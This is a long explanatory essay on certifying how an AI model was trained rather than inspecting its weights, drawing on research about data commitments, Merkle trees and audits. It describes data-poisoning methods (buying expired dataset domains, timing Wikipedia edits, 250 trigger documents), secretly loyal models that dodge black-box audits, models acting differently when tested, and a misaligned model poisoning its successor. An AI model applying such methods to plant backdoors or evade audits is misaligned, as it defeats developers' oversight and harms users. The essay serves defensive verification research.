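# Certifying how an AI model was trained instead of inspecting its weights

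## Why certify the training instead of inspecting the weights

A training certificate is evidence of how an AI model was trained. The party that trained the model, the trainer, hands over a training record containing the data and their order, the code and settings, the random seeds, and the copies of the model saved during training. The certificate lets someone else, the verifier, check that this record is true and complete, usually with far less computing power than the trainer had. Developers, regulators and customers want to know what goals a powerful model will pursue once it is in use, and whether anyone has built a hidden loyalty into it. Nobody can yet determine this reliably by inspecting the model itself.

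### What training does to the weights

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of simple arithmetic steps that use them to turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

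A program, not a person, sets those numbers, using gradient descent. For example, a model with a single weight w might predict y as w times x and train on a single example, x = 2 and y = 6. The objective is the quantity that training should make small, here the squared error (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16. The negative slope means that increasing w slightly would reduce the error, so the program raises w by the size of the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8, then to 2.28, and then approaches 3.

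Training a real model does this for every weight at once, on a small batch of examples at a time. The optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into changes. Most optimizers keep running averages of earlier slopes, so a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, often has to include the optimizer's state as well as the weights. The seed is the number from which the program derives all its random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Once the trainer has fixed the data, code, objective, optimizer and seed, arithmetic determines the final weights, although in practice small differences between chips also affect them.

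The program never writes down a goal. In a model with one weight, w = 3 is easy to interpret, but in a language model, whatever corresponds to a goal is spread over a great many unlabelled weights. Most interpretability research looks at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a more literal form of inspection, in which a language model is trained to read another network's static weights and report what that network has learned to do. The trained model's main limitation was in working through several linked steps of computation in a single pass. It overcame this when it only read off the weights and ordinary software did the calculations.

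Finding a hidden disposition in a full-sized language model is harder. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models, trained the models not to reveal them, and had an automated investigator look for them with different tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues for interpretability research but concedes that alignment work still relies on fine-tuning and data curation rather than on understanding the model.

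Testing a model's behaviour does not make up for what inspecting its weights misses. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that if a model can pick up cues that it is being tested, several different underlying dispositions will fit the results of any finite set of tests equally well. The paper demonstrates this with a small Llama model, fine-tuned for the purpose, that complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the same intent was only implicit. Some planted behaviour is even harder to detect. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient inspection can find.

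### Rice's theorem and the papers that use it

Several papers argue that no tool, however good, could change this, and most of them rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never outputs a recipe for nerve gas" is both. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program. Any candidate algorithm will give a wrong answer or run forever on at least one program.

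The proof relies on the halting problem. For any computation, one can write a program that first runs the computation and then misbehaves. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given computation stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. To certify that program, a checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

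The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to prove safe, such as any that lack an instruction for the forbidden action. The theorem also assumes that programs have no limit on memory or running time, which matters a good deal here.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, used Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs will always satisfy a given judge. The same paper explains why the question is decidable for a fixed model with bounded inputs. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops, and if its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can in principle try all 2^L of them. Trying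 them all is infeasible in practice, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has roughly 10^4,699 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues add that running the model in a loop, as in an agent that controls when it stops, can make the question undecidable again unless the designer imposes a step limit.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, also accepts that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. A weaker result, NP-hardness, does apply to them, meaning that every known algorithm for the general problem takes, in the worst case, a time that explodes with the size of the network. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, concludes that verifying safety is coNP-complete. One bad input is a short proof that a model is unsafe, but a safe model may have no short proof of its safety.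 Yao assumes a model flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a given set of inputs, and requires a guarantee for every input.

Other papers reach stronger results by making stronger assumptions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, with inputs of any length. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input can take time doubly exponential in its size, partly because the shortest accepted input can itself be that long, which is longer than anything a deployed model will ever read. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) assumes a system that rewrites itself without limit, and grants that the question is decidable, though possibly intractable, for any single fixed,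 finite system. Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a general intelligence would need a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn itself into. That is a fair point about a system that keeps retraining itself, but it doesn't apply to a frozen file of weights.

The assumptions of Agarwal's second theorem fit badly for a different reason. The proof covers only verifiers who query the model's outputs. Its example is a model with one weight θ, between 0 and 1, that outputs 1 whenever its input x exceeds θ. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier whose queries all miss that range cannot tell them apart. But a verifier who holds the weights can read θ, so the theorem is a limit on testing, much like Santos-Grueiro's.

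Worst-case hardness survives all of this, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, is right to stress that it does not make every restricted system hard to verify. Pérez-Acle measured how far apart the worst and the ordinary case can be. Among 2.2 million random short programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps exposed every one of those whose status could be established. Trouble came from programs written against the checker. A trained network is neither a random short program nor a hand-built trap, so nobody can read its difficulty off either figure. Small experiments are not very encouraging: Agarwal trained a network with only 129 weights to keep its output above a threshold throughout a square region, and a checking method that never gives false assurance certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and came back inconclusive on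 the larger ones. (The network scored only 95% on a grid of test points, so it may really have broken the rule in places.)

On balance, the theorems are a poor reason to give up on inspecting honestly trained models. They matter more when the trainer may be hostile, because a hostile trainer can search for the worst case.

### Checking the run instead

The verifier of a training certificate instead has to determine whether a particular training program, run with particular data and a particular seed, produced these weights. The program is known in advance and runs for a fixed number of steps on fixed data, so anyone with enough computers can find out by running it again. That may take as much computation as the original training, which is a serious obstacle, but no impossibility theorem rules it out.

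Pérez-Acle's analysis supports certifying the training. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable rule that admits every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, so it doesn't have to classify every program. Under an existing scheme called proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the gatekeeper can check, and the gatekeeper rejects any program without one, including many safe ones. A verifier could treat models the same way and refuse those whose trainers kept no usable record. Pérez-Acle also found that finite evidence can confirm that a program has done something visible, but in general cannot confirm that it will never do something. Finite evidence can therefore confirm a training step that has already happened. It is harder to confirm that nothing else happened, and a dishonest trainer would probably try to cheat by leaving steps out of the record.

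Checking the run also suits the question of whether someone planted a goal, because that question is about the model's history. Suppose one trainer runs gradient descent on the one-weight model until w rounds to 3, and another opens the file and types 3. The two files are identical, so inspecting them could not show which trainer made which, but a true record of the training would.

A record is useful only if the trainer fixes its contents before there is a reason to alter them. The trainer can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes unpredictably if any part of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Both are 64 characters long, and the fingerprint of a file holding a trillion words would be the same length. Nobody has published two different files with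 the same SHA-256 hash, or a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing.

That makes a hash usable as a commitment, a published value that binds its author to data not yet shown. For example, the trainer publishes the hash of the data file in January, before training begins. In June the trainer shows the file to the verifier, who hashes it again and compares the two values. If the trainer has removed a single sentence in the meantime, the values will differ. An outsider can guess the content if it is short. If the file holds only "yes" or "no", they can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing and reveal it later with the file. A commitment with a reliable publication date shows what the file contained on that date. The verifier has to establish separately whether the trainer then used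 that file and whether it contains anything harmful.

### Two steps, and how the second can fail

The case for training certificates therefore has two steps:

1. The training record is true and complete.
2. A true record supports a conclusion about the model's goals.

Certifying the training avoids the hardness results only in step 1. Suppose a fast method could judge without error, from any true record, whether the resulting model is safe. A true record could read "start from these weights and train for zero steps", and the method would then have to judge arbitrary weights, which is the original problem. Step 2 therefore has to rely on narrower kinds of record, such as runs that start from random weights the trainer did not choose, and on what people know about how training shapes a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* goes further and argues that nobody can fully establish alignment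 without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimizes for. If that is correct, a record can supplement inspection but cannot replace it.

Agarwal's threshold model shows how step 1 can succeed while step 2 fails. The input x is the riskiness of a request, from 0 to 1, and an output of 1 means that the model refers the request to a human. The developer wants the model to refer every request above 0.05. The training data are nine requests, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, all marked for referral. The training program uses the seed to choose a starting threshold θ, then lowers it by 0.1 at a time until the model refers all nine. With one seed, θ starts at 0.34 and ends at 0.04. With another, it starts at 0.56 and ends at 0.06.

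Both records are true. A verifier who repeats either run reproduces its θ and finds nothing malicious in the data. Yet the second model lets through every request between 0.05 and 0.06. The data didn't determine how the model would treat that range, so the result depended on the seed and the program's inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some of the models that fit the data rather than others.

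In this case anyone can spot the fault by reading θ, but that is impossible with billions of weights, and training may leave the model's goal undetermined instead of a cut-off. Imagine an agent that learns to play a game in which the exit door is green on every training level. "Go to the exit" and "go to whatever is green" earn the same reward. If the agent later walks skilfully past a grey exit towards a green wall, this is what Großmann, following earlier work, describes as goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting. Nobody planted that goal. A verifier with the complete training record could rule out that someone had secretly added levels to reward chasing green, but still could not tell which of the two goals the agent had learned until the grey exit appeared.

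## Deciding what the certificate must rule out

Before checking a training record, a verifier has to decide who might have falsified it and how. A method that catches a rogue employee may not catch their employer, because the employer controls the computers that produce the record. The decision also affects how much checking is needed, since ruling out a few hidden sentences of training data takes far more work than ruling out a secret second dataset.

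### Who might cheat

The most obvious party to guard against is the trainer. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) consider a company that trains on data its regulator forbids and then hands over a false list of its training data. They assume that the company will lie only if it expects to get away with it, so the verifier has to make lying risky, not impossible. They also consider countries that distrust each other's claims about military AI.

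In other cases the company is the victim. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, considers attacks by a foreign power with skilled hackers, an employee, a misaligned AI system, or some combination of these. The company then has good reason to help the verifier, but it may not know that its record is false, since an employee who can slip in data may also be able to edit the log.

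An outsider may not need to tamper with the training log to backdoor a model. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. Pliny put malicious text in public code repositories, which ended up in the model's training data. A complete and accurate record of that training would have contained the text.

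An AI system could also interfere with another model's training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor long before its own public release. If AI agents both prepare the training data and maintain the log, the verifier can trust the log no more than it trusts the agents.

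The attacker's aim matters too, because some tampering is easy to find without a certificate. IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It considers political bias the least worrying form of subversion, since ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Forethought concentrates on harder cases, in which a model might pursue a hidden goal all the time or only after reading a password. A password might also switch off the model's safety training so that it obeys whatever instruction follows. A secretly loyal model that did most of a company's AI research could pass its loyalty on to every later model.

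According to the Forethought piece, such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, and behavioural tests could probably still catch a secret loyalty in January 2026. The *AuditBench* results are a reason for caution about the second claim, because the automated investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour.

### What they might do

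An attacker can add data that never appears in the record, such as a few hundred conversations that teach the model a password. A trainer can also skip data that the record lists, such as a large set of safety examples. Someone with access to the weights can change them directly.

Choosing the seed is a subtler trick. In Agarwal's threshold model, the seed determined whether the model let some risky requests through. A trainer who wanted this flaw could try seeds until it appeared, then submit a true record of that one run. Or the trainer could have a model without this flaw certified and deploy a different one. Checking the record alone would not expose either trick, because the record is true in both cases.

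### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues gave a formal definition for the part of the problem that concerns data. In their notation, slightly simplified, D is the data that the trainer really used, in order, and W is the final weights. M contains the settings needed to repeat the training, including the optimizer and the seeds. J is a witness, meaning extra evidence that the trainer collects during the run. In practice J is a series of checkpoints W₀, W₁ and so on, ending in W. The verifier applies a test V, which gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A valid Proof-of-Training-Data protocol has to meet two requirements:

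1. An honest record passes with high probability: Pr[V(D, M, J, W) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁.
2. A false record fails with high probability: Pr[V(D′, M′, J′, W) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂, for every false record with D′ ≠ D that an attacker could feasibly compute.

δ₁ limits the rate of false alarms and δ₂ the rate of missed lies, and both should be far below one half. If δ₁ is 0.01, the verifier wrongly rejects at most about one honest trainer in a hundred. The probabilities account for the verifier's random choice of what to check, any randomness the attacker uses, and hardware noise, which prevents even an honest record from matching a repeat perfectly.

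The second requirement is that the certificate must work against attackers with a great deal of computing power. An earlier idea, Proof-of-Learning, was meant for disputes over who owns a model, and it only had to stop a thief who used less computation than the original training. A company that lies about its own data has already done the training, and may be willing to use even more computation to hide what it did.

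Nobody has met the second requirement with little computation, because D′ ≠ D includes records that are false about a single example. Suppose a verifier can check only 10 of the 1,000 stretches of a training run, chosen at random, and each check is perfect. If the trainer falsified 300 stretches, the verifier will catch the lie about 97% of the time. If the trainer falsified one, the chance of catching it is 1%, so δ₂ is 0.99. Choi and colleagues accept this limit and offer heuristic tests that aim to catch records that are false about a substantial fraction of the data. These tests suit a regulator who wants to know roughly what went into a model, but they are poorly suited to finding backdoors, because an attacker will try to plant one with as little data as possible.

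The definition also leaves out the settings, so a record with the right data but a false seed or optimizer does not count as false under the second requirement. Shavit had earlier defined a harder problem that includes the settings, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, but had not solved it. A training certificate needs this harder version because a seed alone can determine which of two models the trainer gets.

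### Why a repeatable record can still be false

To meet the second requirement, a protocol needs two properties, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the stated data could not have produced. In the one-weight model from earlier, which predicts y as w times x, the first training step moved w from 1 to 1.8. If the record gives 1.5 as the result, a verifier who repeats the step gets 1.8 and knows the record is false.

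Uniqueness means that the trainer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same final weights. Suppose the trainer wants to hide the example it used. It submits a made-up record in which w started at its final value, 3, and the training data were x = 5, y = 15. At w = 3 the prediction is already right, so the slope is zero and w doesn't change. The verifier can repeat every step of this record without finding a mistake.

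The same trick works on a model of any size. The trainer claims that the initial weights W₀ were already the final weights W, and that training on some harmless dataset left them almost unchanged. Requiring the record to be faithful doesn't prevent this, because the recorded run could really take place. The protocol therefore has to restrict which runs are acceptable, and in particular must stop the trainer from choosing the starting weights.

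That restriction is not enough, because a trainer who starts honestly at w = 1 and keeps the step size at 0.05 can still reach exactly w = 3 in one step by making up the example x = 2, y = 12. Attackers can also construct or reorder a large model's training data so that each update pushes the weights towards a chosen target. The trainer therefore also has to fix the data and their order before the run.

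### Plans A, B and C

Forethought describes three levels of protection that a company might have against secret loyalties. Under Plan C, the weakest, the company audits the trained model by testing its behaviour and examining its internals, but does not reliably prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another. Plan B adds reliable protection against swapping the weights or the deployed model's prompt. Plan A adds tamper-proof tracking of all training data, which the company can use to filter out poisoned data before training or to guide its audits afterwards.

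The author suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at Plan C. If so, an attacker has little need for sophisticated data poisoning, because they can fine-tune a copy of the model to be secretly loyal and deploy it without an audit. This is an ordinary computer security problem, which no advance in machine learning would fix. The author expects Plan B to eventually be insufficient, but thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could speed up the engineering. That seems optimistic, because those AI systems might be secretly loyal themselves, and someone at the company still has to make the work a priority.

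IAPS recommends similar measures, including tamper-proof logs, auditable records of where training data came from, audits of the model, and monitoring in deployment. It considers all of these underdeveloped and doubts that market incentives will fix that. It also proposes that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models.

Even Plan A falls short of a training certificate. The company keeps the record for its own use, so Plan A can protect an honest company from its employees and from hackers, but a customer or regulator who suspects the company itself needs evidence that the company could not have made up.

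### What outsiders can see now

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. It said it would show evaluators more than it shows the public. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR staff have roughly the same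 internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

METR may therefore be able to look at training data, but its first big assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), instead estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Gyges had already argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

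OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, but its terms explicitly mention training data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the evaluation.

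The four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions they will study, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI will provide selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training.
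- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. It will see checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls this "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more.
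- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Some outsiders see training data and logs, within a scope that OpenAI has agreed to. They may well find faults in what they see, but they cannot establish from a selection that nothing else went into the model, and a dishonest trainer would leave the poisoned data out of the selection. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the verifier receives the whole record and keeps it confidential. The assessors' stated tasks also don't include checking that the deployed model is the audited one, so these arrangements do little to confirm or refute Forethought's guess about Plan C.

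The table below assumes a verifier who holds the whole record and can afford to repeat every step of it.

| Kind of cheating | Would repeating every recorded step expose it? | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data that the record leaves out | Yes, unless the effect is smaller than the normal noise between chips | Repeated steps that give different weights; chip logs that show more computation than the record explains |
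| Listing data that the trainer never used | Yes, with the same exception | Repeated steps that give different weights; no sign that the model memorised the listed examples |
| Hiding harmful content in data that the record does list | No | A search of the data themselves |
| Changing the weights by hand | Yes, with the same exception | Two neighbouring checkpoints that the recorded steps do not connect |
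| Trying many seeds and keeping a convenient one | No | Proof that the trainer could not choose the seed |
| Inventing a starting point or dataset that leads to the same weights | No | Starting weights that follow from a seed the trainer did not choose; a commitment to the data and their order, dated before the run |
| Swapping the finished model for another | No | A signed statement from the chips in use that the hash of the weights they are running matches the hash of the certified weights |

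## Committing to the training data and searching it for planted content

A trainer can commit to a dataset by publishing the hash of a single file containing all of it, but a verifier then needs the whole file to check even one document, and few trainers will hand that over. A Merkle tree commits the trainer to every document at once while letting it reveal them one at a time.

### One hash for ten billion documents

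For a dataset of eight documents, d₁ to d₈, the trainer builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each document separately, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. Join each pair of neighbouring hashes and hash the result. h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄, and so on, which leaves four hashes.
3. Do the same with those four, which leaves h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. Join these two and hash them. The result is the root.

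The trainer publishes only the root, a single hash of 32 bytes. Suppose the verifier later asks whether d₃ was in the data. The trainer shows d₃ and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The verifier hashes d₃ to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the published root, d₃ was the third document. To pass off a different document, the trainer would need two inputs with the same hash, which nobody has found for SHA-256.

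This membership proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. A dataset of 10 billion documents needs 34 levels, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion and 2³⁴ is about 17.2 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 1.1 kB. The trainer has to store about 20 billion hashes, which take up about 640 GB, much less than the text itself.

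A careful trainer also marks each hash input as either a document or a pair of hashes, so that nobody can present two joined hashes as a document. Each document is hashed with its own secret random string, because a membership proof reveals the hash of the neighbouring document. Without the string, an outsider might guess that document's content and check the guess against the hash.

Choi and colleagues hash every data point separately, join the hashes and hash the result, partly so that the training program can derive its seed from the data. They suggest a Merkle tree for trainers who want to reveal only the data that the verifier needs. Once the tree's root is public, the verifier can also pick positions at random and demand the documents at those positions.

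Proving that a document is absent is harder. Say a newspaper wants to know that a certain article is not in the data. A membership proof shows what one position holds, so if the documents are in arbitrary order, the trainer would have to open all 10 billion positions. If the documents are sorted by their hashes, the trainer can instead open the two neighbouring positions between which the article's hash would fall, and the verifier sees that nothing lies between them. This proof is at most about 2.2 kB.

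The short proof works only if the tree is in order, and a dishonest trainer could put the article in the wrong place. The verifier can rule this out by reading all 10 billion document hashes once, which is 320 GB with no text. Or the trainer can use a sparse Merkle tree, a much deeper tree in which a document's hash determines its position, so the article could be in only one place. Either way, the verifier must compute the article's hash, which conflicts with using secret random strings to protect documents from guessing. Sorting also loses the order in which the model read the documents, so the trainer has to commit to that order separately.

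Even a perfect proof that a document is absent from the training data covers only one exact sequence of bytes. If the trainer removed a comma from an article before training on it, the hash would change and the proof that the original is absent would still succeed. Anyone looking for a paraphrase, or for a poisoned document they have never seen, has to search the text.

### Why a list of web addresses is not enough

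Many published datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the content themselves. Maintainers publish them this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. Even if a trainer committed to such a list before training, two people who downloaded from it could end up with different data.

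*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. A web domain expires when its owner stops paying for it, and whoever buys it next decides what its old addresses return. The researchers checked ten image datasets for expired domains that were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Earlier work had found that this share was enough for some attacks. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired during that time.

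To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains from each and logged the requests without returning any images. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. In a simulation, they altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and succeeded 60% of the time in making a newly trained model mislabel a chosen image.

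Maintainers can prevent this by publishing a hash of the content behind each address, so that users can discard whatever no longer matches. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets began doing this after the researchers contacted them. LAION-5B had come with hashes, but only of the addresses and captions, which didn't protect the images. Strict checking can also discard a lot of harmless data, however. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Many of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing, but a strict check would discard them too, leaving a third of the original dataset.

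A trainer who wants a certificate can avoid that loss by keeping a copy of everything it downloaded and committing to the copy. The commitment fixes the content, but the copy may already contain malicious material. For example, English Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month and processes them in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time malicious edits to enter the snapshot before volunteers reverted them for 6.5% of articles. The hash of that snapshot would still be valid, and the snapshot would permanently contain the malicious edits.

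### From raw text to what the model reads

Several programs process the downloaded text before the first training step, and a trainer can misuse any of them:

- Filtering removes documents that look useless or harmful. A filter that dropped most criticism of one politician would change the model without adding a sentence to the data.
- Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. An exemption for one website could leave a thousand copies of the same message.
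- Tokenization cuts the text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. A verifier who has the text but not the tokenizer cannot repeat a single training step.
- Mixing weights determine how often the training program draws on each source. With a high enough weight, a model could read one small folder a hundred times while reading the rest of the data once.

The trainer therefore has to commit to the raw documents, to the code and settings of each of these programs, and to the final stream of tokens in the order in which the model reads them. (Reinforcement learning produces some of its data during training, so the trainer cannot commit to those in advance.)

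The verifier can test the processing by sampling. Most filters and tokenizers treat each document separately, so the verifier can pick a few thousand raw documents at random, run the committed code on them, and check that the results appear in the token stream. Deduplication depends on the other documents, but for each copy the trainer removed, the verifier can demand a membership proof for the retained copy. Counting the tokens from each source shows whether the trainer used the stated mixing weights. If the trainer exempted only a few hundred documents from the processing, a sample will probably miss them, and that many can be enough to poison the model.

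### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a share, which made large models look safe because an attacker would have to plant a billion words to make up even 0.1% of a trillion.

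The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially the weights). In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter at every size, so the larger models were trained on far more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

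The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens the largest models read. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

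Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They worked out exactly how a single artificial neuron learns to separate two groups of points after an attacker has mislabelled some of them and shifted them, with the shift acting as the trigger. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned points needs a trigger ten times stronger if the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, but only about three times stronger if it can also learn a feature of its own, because it then learns to detect the trigger. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, but they also found a similar gap in networks trained on small image datasets.

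The figure of 250 may not apply in every case. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. More complex behaviour may need more examples. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

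Random sampling is unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents in a large dataset. If a dataset of 10 billion documents includes 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of a million has a 2.5% chance of containing any of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the verifier would have to read about 120 million documents. A program could scan all 10 billion, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, the verifier would have a million false alarms to sort through. Random gibberish would be easy to recognise, but text planted to influence whom a model serves may not be.

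### Searching for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can find a planted loyalty in a finished model and in its training data. They fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help a particular politician, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

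The training file contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of them, the assistant encouraged an extremist who supported the chosen politician. In the rest, it refused because the user was not an extremist or supported someone else. On new conversations that met both conditions, the trained models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extremist and at most 1% of those about a different politician. A version trained without the refusals showed it in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively.

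The two researchers then audited the models by sending prompts and reading the replies. They compared auditors who knew different amounts. The least informed auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Better-informed auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty, which politician it served, or both. The auditors used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly, writing the beginning of its answer, or letting it make up both sides of a conversation.

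No technique detected the loyalty in any model unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user to imitate. With the name, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17%. An automated auditor called Petri did no better without full knowledge, and gave the trained and untrained models similar scores. When Petri was given both the politician's name and the type of user, it elicited the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar replies in 70% of its conversations, so the behaviour alone did not prove that a loyalty had been planted.

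An auditor with a list of suspects could try each name in turn. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, knowing fully what sets off the loyalty. The fixed techniques succeeded 18% of the time for the right politician and 4–8% for four others. But the work multiplies with the number of possible beneficiaries and conditions. The audits were also small, with most figures based on 20 or 30 attempts, and they did not include tools that look inside the model.

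Searching the training data was more successful. The researchers trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, diluting the poisoned conversations with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. All three learned the loyalty and showed it 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. The researchers then asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each mix from 1 to 5 for how concerning each was as training data. Their prompt did not mention politicians or loyalties.

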